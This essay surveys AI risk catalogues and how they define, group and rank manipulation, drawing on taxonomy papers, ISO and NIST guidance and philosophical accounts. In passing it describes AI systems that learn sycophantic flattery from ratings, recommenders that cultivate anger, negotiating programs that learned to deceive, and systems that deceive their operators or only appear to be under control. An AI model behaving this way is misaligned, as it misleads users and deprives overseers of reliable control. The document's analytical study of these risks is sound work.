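# Catalogues of societal risks from artificial intelligence and how they order manipulation

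## What AI risk catalogues are and how they put risks in order

An AI risk catalogue is a published list of the harms that artificial intelligence may cause. The entries range from harms that already happen daily, such as fraud, discrimination and leaks of private data, to harms that have not happened, such as people losing control of AI systems completely. Catalogues vary widely in length. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written for policymakers, discusses eight risks, while the AI Risk Repository, a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), holds 1,725 entries taken from earlier lists. Manipulation, meaning influence that works by misleading people or exploiting weaknesses in how they decide, appears in both short and long catalogues but has no consistent place in either.

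Most of the lists come from researchers. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the MIT database, covers 74 documents that classify AI risks in general. Of these, 59 were journal articles, conference papers or preprints (papers posted before peer review), and 15 were reports. All but five appeared after 2020. The true number of lists is certainly higher, since the search left out documents that were not in English or that covered only one industry or one kind of risk.

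The compilers write for several kinds of reader. Developers can check a design against the list during a review, auditors can build a test plan from it, and researchers look for gaps in it. Regulators need concrete examples to specify what words like "harm" mean in a statute.

A catalogue can order its risks by grouping them into categories or by ranking them on a stated criterion. A catalogue that only groups risks is a taxonomy. The two kinds of ordering are easy to confuse because a taxonomy's categories must appear in some sequence, and readers tend to assume the first is the most important. Slattery and colleagues number their categories from one to seven but did not record how likely or severe the risks were, so the numbers are not a ranking.

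### Hazard, harm and risk

A hazard is a possible source of damage, and a harm is the damage done. For example, software that can imitate a relative's voice is a hazard, and a pensioner's loss of savings to a caller who uses it is a harm. Catalogues often mix the two. The MIT database has one heading for dangerous AI capabilities, including persuasion, and another for fraud and targeted manipulation. Anyone who adds up the headings therefore counts part of the same problem twice, once as a capability and once as the damage done by using it.

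Risk involves uncertainty, and definitions of it differ. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the framework, defines risk as a combination of how probable an event is and how large its consequences would be. Slattery and colleagues use a looser definition from the Society for Risk Analysis, "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence".

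A catalogue can meet the looser definition with plain descriptions. To meet NIST's, its compilers must estimate how likely and how damaging each entry is. That will be difficult for most AI harms because, as Bengio and colleagues report, systematic data on how common and how severe they are remains scarce. This probably explains why taxonomies are much easier to find than rankings.

### Criteria for grouping

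Compilers group risks either by how they come about or by what they damage. For the first approach Slattery and colleagues use three criteria:

- **Who causes the harm:** a human, an AI system, or some mixture of the two.
- **With what intent:** the harm is an expected result of someone or something pursuing a goal, or an unexpected one.
- **When:** before the AI system goes into use, or after.

The second approach sorts risks by the area of life they affect, such as privacy, work, public information or the environment. Neither approach is enough by itself, because each can put very different risks in the same category. "Caused by a human, on purpose, after release" covers both a forged essay and a bioweapon. "Misinformation" includes both deliberate lies and chatbot mistakes, which need largely different remedies.

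How a catalogue orders risks matters for manipulation, because cases that all involve misleading influence on people can belong in three different parts of the same taxonomy. If a political operative has a chatbot write thousands of tailored falsehoods, the cause is human and intentional, and the case naturally belongs under misuse by malicious actors. If a chatbot has picked up in training a habit of flattering lonely users, who then come to depend on it, nobody intended that, and the case belongs under problems of human-computer interaction. If a system deceives its own operators in pursuit of a goal they never gave it, the case is a failure of AI safety.

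Causal categories of this kind exclude one another because each risk gets one answer to each question, but areas of life overlap. AI-written disinformation, for example, fits equally well under misinformation and malicious use. Slattery and colleagues put such cases under the single most relevant heading. This is a sensible way to keep a database tidy, but a risk scattered over several headings can look smaller than one with its own heading.

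### Three risks with invented numbers

Ranking risks requires a criterion, and different criteria can reverse the order. Suppose three risks have the following probabilities over the next five years and would cause the following losses if they occurred. The numbers are made up, and the unit of loss is arbitrary.

| Risk | Probability | Loss | Expected loss | Place by likelihood | Place by expected loss | Place by worst case |
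|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted scams | 0.95 | 20 | 19 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Mass manipulation | 0.5 | 60 | 30 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Loss of control | 0.001 | 10,000 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Each risk ranks first in exactly one of the orderings, although all the orderings use the same facts. Two people who agree on every number in the table could therefore still disagree about which risk matters most.

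Ranking by **likelihood** puts scams at the top. This is a reasonable guide to what will need attention soon, but it assumes that the losses from each risk are roughly similar in size, which they plainly are not here. The ranking also depends on how each event is defined. Somebody will certainly suffer an AI-assisted scam in the next five years, so a probability of 0.95 only makes sense for a narrower event, such as scam losses above a given total. An even narrower definition would lower both the probability and the ranking.

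**Expected loss** is probability multiplied by loss. Manipulation ranks first by this measure: 0.5 × 60 = 30, against 19 for scams and 10 for loss of control. The method treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 10,000 as exactly as bad as losing 10 for certain. Many people would reject that if a loss of 10,000 were more than a society could survive.

It also assumes that the inputs are accurate. Loss of control would take first place if its probability exceeded 0.003, because 0.003 × 10,000 equals manipulation's 30. Loss of control has no precedent, so there are no past cases to show whether its probability is 0.001 or 0.004. Manipulation's lead over scams is less sensitive to such errors, since scams would overtake it only if manipulation's probability fell below about 0.32 or its loss fell below 38.

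Deaths, money and damage to democratic institutions also have to be put on one scale before anyone can do the multiplication and compare the results. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) counted either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as "catastrophic". They concede that the levels for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent.

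Ranking by **worst case** puts loss of control first and would do so at any probability above zero. This makes sense if some losses are so large that no one should risk them, or if the probabilities are too uncertain to use. But ranking this way does not separate remote dangers from pressing ones. People can also imagine a terrible outcome for almost any risk, so the order can come to depend on how far the compilers extend each scenario.

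**Severity** is how bad the harm would be if it happened. In the table, ranking by severity gives the same order as ranking by worst case, because each risk has only one possible loss. Real risks have a range of outcomes. For example, the 60 for manipulation might be the average of a 90% chance of losing 10 and a 10% chance of losing 510. Its typical loss would then be 10, below that of scams, while its worst case would be 510. Anyone ranking risks by severity therefore has to state which of these figures they are using.

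Many organisations avoid exact numbers and use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. Suppose each side has three bands, scored 1 to 3, and the user multiplies the two scores. Scams get 3 × 1 = 3, manipulation 2 × 2 = 4 and loss of control 1 × 3 = 3. Manipulation still ranks first, but scams and loss of control now tie, although the expected loss from one is nearly double that from the other. The scores also don't show that one loss is 500 times the size of the other.

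### Other criteria

The reversibility criterion gives extra weight to damage that people cannot repair. A bank can refund a fraud victim, for example, but nobody can rerun an election years later because a campaign of deception swung it. This weighting only works if we can tell in advance which damage will be repairable, and it barely accounts for how much people suffer during the repair.

Ranking risks by the number of people affected is simple and has democratic appeal. But it treats everyone affected as equally hurt, so a misleading advertisement seen by a million people ranks above an event in which a thousand people lose their homes. Manipulation tends to rank high by this measure because one system can reach many people at once.

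Unlike the other criteria, strength of evidence measures how much we know about a danger and indicates little about its size. A ranking based on it favours harms that are old, frequent and easy to record, and in effect treats undocumented harms as if they can wait. NIST warns against this inference, since being unable to measure a risk does not make it either high or low. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while the harm may arrive first if they wait for proof. Evidence seems more useful as a note beside each ranking on how far to trust it than as a ranking of its own.

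Risks can also be ranked by ease of mitigation, meaning where effort would do the most good. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one budget could remove half the expected loss from scams, a tenth from manipulation, or a fifth from loss of control. The savings would be 9.5, 3 and 2, so scams come first even though manipulation has the larger expected loss. This ranking is often the right guide for spending next year's money. However, it assumes that we know how well the countermeasures work, and it can rank a grave risk last because nobody has yet found a remedy, even though the lack of a remedy might be a reason to fund more research.

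### What ISO and NIST advise

People discussing how to set priorities often refer to two general documents on risk management. The older is *Risk management* (2018), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), better known as ISO 31000. It offers guidelines for any organisation and any type of risk, and ISO does not certify anyone against it. A third edition, now a committee draft, will replace it.

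ISO leaves the choice of criterion to the organisation. Before assessing any risks, the organisation decides how it will define and measure likelihood and consequences, how it will work out the level of a risk, and how it will treat risks that combine or follow one another. It then analyses each risk, considering factors such as likelihood, magnitude, timing, the effectiveness of existing controls, and the analyst's confidence. It compares the results with its criteria to decide where to act, and weighs benefits against cost and effort to choose what action to take. The organisation sets down an order only at the end, in the treatment plan.

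This procedure contains no formula. Saeri and colleagues write that ISO 31000 advises ranking risks by "likelihood-weighted impact" and allocating effort in proportion to expected harm, but this is a stronger claim than the text supports. An organisation could comply using either expected loss or worst case as its criterion. ISO cautions that highly uncertain events are hard to quantify, which is a problem when the consequences are severe, and recommends combining techniques.

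ISO 31000 is also difficult to apply to harms that fall on society, because it defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the objectives are the organisation's own. Mild manipulation may serve the objectives of a company that earns money from the time people spend with its chatbot. ISO does tell organisations to take account of their obligations and the views of stakeholders, who include anyone a decision affects, but the company decides how much weight to give those views.

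NIST takes a wider view of who can be harmed, and includes communities, society and the planet. It advises organisations to give the most urgent and thorough treatment to the risks they judge highest in a given setting. It adds that systems which deal directly with people, or whose outputs affect them, may need higher priority at the start. That would cover nearly every system capable of manipulating anyone. NIST does not say how much risk is acceptable, and leaves this to law, industry norms and the organisation itself.

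However, the framework says that development and deployment should stop safely when serious damage is imminent or already under way, or when "catastrophic risks are present". It does not specify how probable a catastrophe must be before the risk counts as "present". In the invented example, loss of control has the lowest expected loss of the three and would get the least attention under the general rule, yet it is the most likely to trigger the order to stop. Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) wrote guidance to accompany the framework on events that could be catastrophic for a whole society.

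On 9 December, NIST (2026) published a draft of the framework's successor, titled "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the US administration is trying to make the replacement term for "artificial intelligence", and the draft covers AI in general. gHale (2026), in *AI Risk Management Framework Updated*, reports that the draft gives more attention to generative AI and to agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The overall structure of four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and 72 subcategories stays the same. NIST is taking comments until 8 February 2027.

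## What counts as manipulation

AI risk catalogues take their ideas about manipulation from computer design, psychology and philosophy, and writers in these fields disagree about what the word covers. The same chatbot behaviour can be manipulation under one definition and ordinary persuasion under another, so the size of the problem depends partly on the definition.

### Persuasive technology

Captology, named from the initials of "Computers As Persuasive Technologies", is the study of computers that change people's attitudes or behaviour. B. J. Fogg set out its terms in *Persuasive Computers* (1998), when the examples were modest, such as a heart monitor that sounds an alarm when an exerciser's pulse leaves a chosen range, or a cartoon character on a CD-ROM that praises children for eating vegetables. Fogg noticed that people respond to a computer as a social being when it plays a role such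 as coach or pet, or follows social rules such as taking turns, and chatbots now do both constantly.

Fogg holds that persuasion requires intent. A rainstorm makes people buy umbrellas, but it doesn't persuade them because it has no intentions. Machines have none either, so he counts a computer as persuasive only if a person supplies the intention. That person may be the designer, someone who gives the device to somebody else (such as a mother who hopes an electronic organiser will make her son tidier), or the user (such as a dieter who buys a calorie counter).

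In a later book, *Persuasive Technology*, Fogg also excluded coercion and deception. Students kept bringing in banner advertisements that falsely warned of a computer emergency, and Fogg told them these were deception and so outside the field. Much of what worries the people who compile risk catalogues is therefore outside it too. The exclusion also did not keep the field harmless. Fogg's 1998 examples included a slot machine whose animation and narration made gambling more compelling, and MIT Technology Review (2010) reported that many of Fogg's former students worked at Facebook and Google or had founded companies that relied on persuasion. Below, "persuasion" has a wider sense than Fogg's and covers both fair and unfair means.

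### Mental shortcuts and how software uses them

In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described three heuristics, or mental shortcuts, that people use to estimate things they cannot calculate. People judge whether something belongs to a category by how typical it looks and how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and they estimate numbers by adjusting from the first figure they see. These shortcuts save effort and usually work, but their errors are predictable. For example, people judge distance partly by how sharp an object looks, so they overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them on a clear day. Anyone who knows which way a shortcut errs can use it to push people in that direction.

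The social psychologist Robert Cialdini studied the shortcuts that people use with one another, including following the crowd (social proof), valuing what is running out (scarcity), deferring to experts (authority) and agreeing with people they like. Software can use these shortcuts too. For example, a travel site's booking assistant could use them to steer customers toward the hotel that pays the site the most commission.

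A customer who has no time to compare fifty hotels relies on the rule that a popular hotel is probably decent. The rule is sensible, since other guests often know things the customer does not. When the assistant writes that forty people booked a hotel today, the customer takes this as evidence of quality, stops comparing and books. But if those forty booked because the assistant had steered them there too for the commission, the rule misleads the customer, because the figure is true but is almost no evidence of the hotel's quality.

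Scarcity makes an offer seem more valuable and rushes the customer. "One room left" beside a countdown clock suggests that others want the room and leaves the customer less time to check whether they do. An assistant can also imitate authority by adopting the confident tone of an experienced travel agent. In people, fluency and confidence accompany knowledge at least some of the time, but a language model can write just as fluently when it is wrong. Flattery is less direct. The assistant praises the customer's taste, and some of the resulting goodwill carries over to the recommendation, although the praise contains no information about the hotel.

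Human salespeople have long done these things. Software can also try each message on thousands of customers, record who books, and send the messages that worked to similar people. Nobody at the travel site needs to know which shortcut made a message work.

### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. An influence is hidden if the target is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what affected the choice. The manipulator intentionally and covertly steers a decision by exploiting weaknesses in how the target decides. These weaknesses include biases that nearly everyone has and personal circumstances such as debt, illness or a teenager's insecurity.

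One of their examples is a psychiatrist's advertisement. It is harmless when shown to people who are looking for medical help, but the same text is manipulative when the advertiser targets people suspected of being depressed at the hours when they probably feel worst. A reviewer who reads only the text would therefore miss the manipulation.

Susser and colleagues think it matters that manipulation is hidden, because a person who knows about an influence can weigh it like any other consideration. They conclude that the basic harm of manipulation is to the person's decision-making. If an app covertly steers someone into eating better, that person is healthier but has lost some understanding of their own reasons. Susser and colleagues accept that a large enough benefit, such as saving a life, can outweigh this harm.

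The obvious difficulty is that some manipulation is done openly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) gives guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure as examples that targets can hardly miss. Susser and colleagues reply that these are usually failed attempts at concealment, and that the person making them is manipulative but hasn't manipulated anyone. This reply fits guilt trips fairly well but fits nagging badly, because a teenager who nags for a new phone conceals nothing and often gets it.

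A published reply, *Autonomy and online manipulation*, argues that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, meaning able to make their own decisions. On this view, researchers have to show by experiment or observation that manipulative technology reduces autonomy. If this is right, compilers cannot list lost autonomy as a harm merely because a product has manipulative features.

### Rational persuasion, manipulation and two kinds of harm

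In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, divide persuasion by text-generating AI into rational persuasion and manipulation. Both are likely to convince people to form, strengthen or change a belief, preference or behaviour. Rational persuasion uses relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. An output is manipulative if it exploits biases and heuristics or misrepresents information, and does so in a way likely to damage the person's decision-making.

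Their definition of a manipulative output does not mention intent or concealment, so testers can apply it to a transcript without knowing what anyone wanted. But the definition depends heavily on the phrase "likely to damage", and a transcript alone may not be enough to judge whether damage is likely.

El-Sayed and colleagues separate process harm, which lies in how someone was influenced, from outcome harm, which lies in what followed. Either can occur without the other. If an AI system uses sound arguments to persuade someone to eat more healthily and the person then develops an eating disorder, that is an outcome harm with no process harm. A fitness app that shames someone into useful exercise does only process harm.

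They focus on process partly because outcomes vary so much with circumstances. Advice to count calories, for example, helps one user and endangers another who is already underweight. They also argue that companies' rules already deal mainly with outcomes, and that work on process prevents some outcome harms too, because people whose reasoning has been impaired tend to choose badly. Their claim that process harms are widely agreed to be bad is less secure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation is not even typically bad, because so much of it eases ordinary social life.

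El-Sayed and colleagues then map six mechanisms of AI persuasion. They chose the mechanisms through a literature review and workshops with academics, and ordered them by risk of process harm.

| Mechanism | Examples of what an AI system may do | Risk of process harm |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | Pose as a human, claim false expertise | Higher |
| Manipulative strategies | Stir up fear or guilt, warn of friends' disapproval, make users doubt their grip on reality | Higher |
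| Anthropomorphism (seeming human) | Use a human name, simulate feelings | Intermediate |
| Trust and rapport | Flatter, agree, mirror the user's mood | Intermediate |
| Alteration of choice environment | Set a default, leave out relevant facts | Intermediate |
| Personalisation | Remember the user, adapt to their views or personality | Lower |

The order reflects how likely each mechanism is to do harm, though El-Sayed and colleagues say it is "not an exact science". Personalisation comes last because fitting a sound argument to its audience does no harm in itself. But it can make the other mechanisms more effective, since scare stories work better on a user the system has identified as anxious. Scoring the mechanisms one at a time misses this effect. The categories are also uneven. "Manipulative strategies" is one mechanism among six, although several of the others can be manipulative too.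 It also includes threats, which many writers would call coercion.

A second map sorts the possible harms into eight types, most of them areas of life:

- **Economic:** a mental health chatbot persuades an anxious user to avoid public places, and the user eventually leaves their job.
- **Physical:** a user follows a chatbot's incorrect treatment plan and does not get effective care.
- **Environmental:** an AI system talks farmers into using an unsafe pesticide.
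- **Psychological:** a chatbot keeps agreeing that nobody understands the user, who then does not look for professional help.
- **Sociocultural:** a romantic companion convinces a user that no one else cares as much.
- **Political:** a voting adviser steers someone to a candidate who opposes one of their core values.
- **Privacy:** a user gives away passwords or other people's personal details.
- **Autonomy:** a user comes to rely on the system for major life choices and gets worse at making them alone.

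One manipulative technique can cause any of the eight types of harm. The scheme lists autonomy both as what every process harm damages and as one of the eight types, so compilers who use both maps could easily count it twice.

### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) mainly concerns systems that manipulate people even though no designer wanted them to. It examines four features that a definition of manipulation might use, but does not settle on a definition.

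A system has an **incentive** to do something if doing it increases the reward it receives in training. Researchers can find incentives by drawing a diagram with arrows from the system's actions to whatever those actions affect, and from there to the reward. If a path from action to reward runs through the user's tastes, the system has an incentive to change those tastes.

Whether a system has an incentive to change its users depends heavily on how far ahead it optimises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a video service can show a user either varied clips or angry ones. The user watches varied clips for 30 minutes a day. The user watches angry clips for only 20 minutes a day in the first week, but then acquires a taste for them and watches for 45 minutes a day. A system that maximises today's viewing picks the varied clips. Over a year, however, the varied clips yield 30 × 365 = 10,950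 minutes, while the angry clips yield 20 × 7 + 45 × 358 = 16,250. A system that maximises viewing over the year therefore has an incentive to change the user, though it may have too little data or ability to find that strategy.

Carroll and colleagues say a system has **intent** behind a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves some objective. This definition implies nothing about consciousness. One possible test is to change the effects of the system's actions and see whether it adapts to keep its influence over the person. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent, or on how much of it is needed for a behaviour to count as manipulation.

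**Covertness** is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Asking people what they noticed is unreliable because they may misunderstand the system, and the question itself can prompt them to say they noticed something.

Identifying harm requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. People's views change anyway, and some changes are for the better, as when a news service keeps its readers informed. To measure the harm from a recommender (software that chooses which posts or videos to show), researchers must decide whether to compare it with a feed in date order, a competitor's product or no platform at all. Each comparison can give a different answer, and deciding which changes are bad is partly political.

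### Deception, coercion, nudging and misinformation

**Deception** means causing someone to hold a false belief in pursuit of some other aim. Susser, El-Sayed, Carroll and their colleagues all treat it as a special case of manipulation. It does not require a false statement. Carroll and colleagues give the example of telling someone about real recent plane crashes to keep them off a plane.

Coercion leaves the target only one acceptable option, whereas manipulation leaves the options in place and interferes with the target's reasoning. A person who hands a wallet to a mugger reasons soundly, but has only terrible options. Some cases fall in between, such as a companion chatbot that threatens to end a friendship unless the user stays online.

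A **nudge** is a deliberate change in how someone presents a choice, without removing any of the options. Susser and colleagues think some nudges are manipulative. Putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria probably is, since it relies on customers not noticing, though Susser and colleagues add that the benefit may justify it. A nutrition label is not manipulative, because it gives shoppers something to think about.

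**Misinformation** is false content, whatever the reason for it. A chatbot that gets a medicine dose wrong spreads misinformation without manipulating anyone. Compilers who file manipulation under misinformation, as some do, tend to leave out manipulation that uses only true statements, such as the psychiatrist's well-timed advertisement.

### Four hard cases

The first case is **a true but one-sided argument**. A user asks a chatbot about a pension product, and it lists five real advantages but leaves out the high fee. El-Sayed and colleagues give relevant facts as a mark of rational persuasion, but they also list cherry-picking among the ways of altering a choice environment. The answer probably counts as manipulation under their condition about damaged decision-making, because the user needed to know about the fee. For Susser and colleagues, it depends on whether the user could tell that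 the chatbot was being selective. A barrister's closing speech is just as one-sided, but everyone in court knows whose side the barrister is on. People generally expect balanced advice from an assistant, so one-sidedness is harder to excuse in a chatbot than in a barrister or an advertisement.

An openly declared emotional appeal divides the definitions more sharply. Suppose a charity's chatbot announces that it will describe one hungry child because such stories make people give more. Under the hidden-influence definition, this is not manipulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that someone who knows about an influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. A donor who gives resentfully would then have been coerced, which seems too strong for someone who could have closed the window. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) treats covertness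 as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that it fails for guilt trips.

Another group of philosophers regards manipulation as trickery, meaning an attempt to give someone a faulty belief, a faulty emotion or a misplaced focus of attention. On this account, an emotional appeal is manipulative if it tries to produce a feeling that doesn't fit the facts. Graphic pictures of diseased lungs frighten smokers, but the fear is appropriate because smoking is dangerous. A charity appeal about one child is fair if the child's situation is typical of those the charity helps, because the donor's pity is then appropriate. This seems to be the best account of emotional appeals, although it has trouble explaining how nagging could be manipulative, since nagging involves no trick.

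The third case is **a recommender that nobody designed to manipulate**. Engineers train it to maximise viewing time, and it ends up promoting content that makes people angry, because anger keeps them watching. Something like this may already have happened, since Carroll and colleagues report that companies had to demote angry posts and clickbait. They add that other forces, such as what people choose to post, could explain part of the pattern. The engineers intended to hold people's attention but not to exploit their anger, so it is doubtful whether Susser and colleagues' definition applies. A definition based on how the influence works would include the case.

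The last case is **a chatbot that flatters because users rated flattery highly**. Developers commonly train chatbots on human ratings: people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they will prefer, and the chatbot is trained further to give answers with high predicted scores. If raters like praise, answers that contain it will tend to score higher. There is some evidence for each step. El-Sayed and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Fogg and Clifford Nass in which people, under some conditions, thought better of an interaction when the computer flattered them, and a 2023 study in which larger language models agreed more with users who were wrong, even about arithmetic.

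A rater's preference for a kind answer does not mean that users asked for flattery. The rater has not agreed to kind answers about everything, and may not be one of the people who later use the chatbot. Whether praise serves the user depends on the request. Someone who shares a poem and hopes for encouragement gets what they wanted, but someone who asks whether a business plan will work, and gets praise, makes an expensive decision on bad information. The user can see the praise but not the training that produced it, so the influence is at least partly hidden.

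### Does manipulation need intent?

The recommender and the flattering chatbot both raise the question of whether manipulation requires intent. Carroll and colleagues give a good reason for keeping intent in the definition. Systems in training sometimes try actions at random, and one might be covert, harmful and rewarded. If the system never repeats it, "manipulation" seems the wrong word for an accident. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman also use intent to distinguish purposeful manipulation from the incidental kind.

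Requiring intent seems too strict even for people. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that manipulation requires only wanting someone to do something and being reckless about how one gets them to do it. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and although Joan does not consciously intend this, many readers would call her behaviour manipulative. Defenders of the intent requirement can deny that Joan manipulates anyone, but they then have to say the same about small children, who seem to manipulate their parents well before they can form complicated plans.

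One way to apply this to machines is to drop the requirement altogether, and another is to keep it and accept that software never manipulates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many people will probably find both unappealing, and it describes positions in between. Some philosophers say that technology manipulates only in a looser sense. Michael Klenk defines manipulation as influence exerted without caring whether it shows people good reasons, which fits a system trained only to increase viewing time fairly well.

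Another option is to look for intent in people, as Fogg did. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists four places to look: the designer's aims, the product's purpose, the user's aims, and the foreseeable effects. The last is closer to negligence than to intent. It would cover the flattering chatbot, because a developer who trains a system on approval can foresee that it will learn to please. It is harder to apply when a system finds a strategy nobody could have predicted.

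Whether manipulation requires intent also matters in law, because the EU's AI Act refers to "purposefully manipulative" techniques. For catalogues, foreseeable effect seems the better test, since their main use is to prevent harm and the person manipulated is no better off if nobody meant it. Compilers can still record intent separately, as Slattery and colleagues do for every risk in the MIT database. Dropping intent from the definition does not excuse anyone. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for the safety of systems that behave in ways they did not plan.

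### The objection that all communication uses heuristics

If manipulation means exploiting mental shortcuts, it may include nearly everything people say to each other. Applicants dress up for interviews, and lecturers speak with more confidence than they feel. A surgeon describing an operation has to give a 90% survival rate, a 10% death rate, or both in some order. Some evidence suggests patients are more likely to agree to the operation when they hear the survival rate. No wording is neutral, so it may seem unfair to call any wording manipulative.

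One reply is that some influence is unavoidable, but that this does not excuse deliberate influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man travelling to a job interview on a packed underground train. He cannot avoid bumping into people, but that does not entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes. Inevitability is therefore no excuse for deliberate influence, but the example does not show which deliberate uses of a shortcut are wrong.

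A better test is whether the shortcut leads people roughly where good reasons would have led them. A patient who trusts a competent doctor uses the authority shortcut and ends up with a well-supported belief, but one who trusts a chatbot posing as a doctor may not. Similarly, under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, exploiting a heuristic counts as manipulation only if it also damages decision-making. But someone still has to decide which reasons count. A cigarette advertisement may serve a smoker's wish for pleasure and work against their wish to live long.

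The test also counts against a distinction made in some AI research. In *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI*, Kong (2025) assumes that manipulation works on fast, automatic thinking and rational persuasion on slow, deliberate thinking. On that assumption, relying on a good doctor's word would look like a response to manipulation, while a long, dishonest statistical argument would pass as rational persuasion because it takes effort to follow.

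Others reply that manipulation comes in degrees. Susser and colleagues consider this possibility, and Cohen argues that manipulation lies on a continuum, with clear cases at either end and no sharp boundary between them. This fits ordinary usage, but it makes instances of manipulation hard to count. Kong plans to have a research team label about 1,000 online comments as rational persuasion and another 1,000 as manipulation, then test whether language models can tell them apart. If Cohen is right, many comments will fall in the middle, and the results will depend on where the team draws the line.

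## Lists reasoned from scenarios, from near-term harms to long-term dangers

Some catalogues rest mainly on reasoning. Their compilers consider how a technology works and who might use it, then work out what could go wrong, often inventing a scenario for each entry. Four lists from 2021 to 2023 show how much the results can vary. Newer catalogues have incorporated or superseded them, but later compilers kept many of their categories and continued to list manipulation in several places.

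### Four lists from 2021 to 2023

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company DeepMind, described 21 risks of the systems behind chatbots in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021). They gathered the risks from research in several fields, civil society groups and news reports, and added some from their own experience. They grouped them into six areas: discrimination and toxic language, leaks of private or dangerous information, misinformation, malicious uses, human-computer interaction, and wider effects on jobs, access and the environment. For each area, they explained how the harm arises. For example, models leak private data because the text they learned from contains it. They also marked each risk as "observed" or "anticipated".

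Manipulation appears in two of the six areas. Under malicious uses, someone trains a model to imitate a particular person, tests messages on the imitation, and sends the real person the one that worked best. Under human-computer interaction, a user asks a chatbot what to cook, and it replies by asking how the user feels, which draws out private information that somebody could exploit later. Weidinger and colleagues marked both as anticipated, although they cited a 2017 experiment in which negotiating programs learned to deceive without being designed to. The word "manipulation" is in the headings of both entries but not in the overview table, which is the only part they recommend to readers who have one minute.

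The list leaves out risks that depend on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, or on abilities several large advances away. The categories in the MIT database are based on a 2022 revision of the list, with one added for failures of AI safety.

Critch and Russell sorted risks by accountability in *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of harms to whole societies. They asked whose actions lead to a harm, whether those people act as a united group, and whether they act deliberately. The method comes from fault trees, the diagrams that safety engineers use to check that they have covered every way a machine can fail. If the branches at each step cover all the possibilities, every risk must fit somewhere. They admit that completeness guarantees little, since a taxonomy based on whether the day of the month is a prime number would also be complete.

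Critch and Russell list six types of risk: harms for which nobody in particular is responsible, products with a bigger impact than their makers expected, products with a worse impact than expected, wilful indifference by makers, criminal use, and use by states as a weapon. Manipulation is central to several of their stories but is not a type of its own. In one story, an email assistant gets more positive feedback when it makes users nervous, so it learns to warn them that friends may take offence, and people gradually stop trusting each other. Critch and Russell class this as a worse-than-expected impact. In another, a company's automated tests find that it gains customers when its product leads users to create problems for each other that only the product can solve. Some employees complain, but the company carries on, so this counts as wilful indifference. The software behaves in much the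 same way in both stories, and the type depends on what the company knew and did about it. This helps in deciding whom to regulate, but it puts similar cases of manipulation under different types.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) covers only catastrophes and sorts them by cause. People may deliberately use AI to cause harm, competition may push companies and armies into using unsafe systems, organisations may have accidents, and AI systems may escape human control.

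Hendrycks and colleagues put "persuasive AIs" under malicious use, along with bioterrorism. In their scenario, AI systems write personalised falsehoods for millions of people, and whoever controls a companion chatbot can deliver them through something the user regards as a friend. A small group ends up controlling what everyone else hears, either because only a few people have these tools or because everyone has them and the public, no longer knowing what to believe, retreats to a handful of trusted sources. That group might then use surveillance and autonomous weapons to keep power permanently. Hendrycks and colleagues add that a public that cannot agree on facts would struggle to discuss the other dangers on the list, so on their account manipulation makes those dangers worse.

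They discuss deception in a separate chapter on losing control, which covers AI systems that only appear to be under control. Manipulation that nobody planned fits badly under malicious use, even though one of the three had written about it a few months earlier. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) noted that systems may persuade people in practice even if nobody designed them to.

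AI Impacts' *List of possible risks from AI* (2023) is the loosest of the four. Its 41 entries, many of them from replies to a tweet by the researcher Katja Grace, are grouped under 11 headings in no order of importance. "Widespread manipulation & scams" is under misinformation, propaganda that wins support for terrible governments is under political consolidation, and chatbots that make human relationships harder are under "miscellaneous". Asking widely brought in worries that a more systematic compiler might have missed, such as an overreaction to AI in which humanity gives up on growth. Existential risk, meaning extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, has only one entry because the list was for people's other concerns.

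### Near-term and long-term risks

People often describe the difference between a list like Weidinger's and one like Hendrycks's as a divide between near-term and long-term risks. The debate has been bad-tempered, with some researchers who work on present harms calling talk of extinction a distraction, and some who work on extinction risk considering present harms tiny by comparison.

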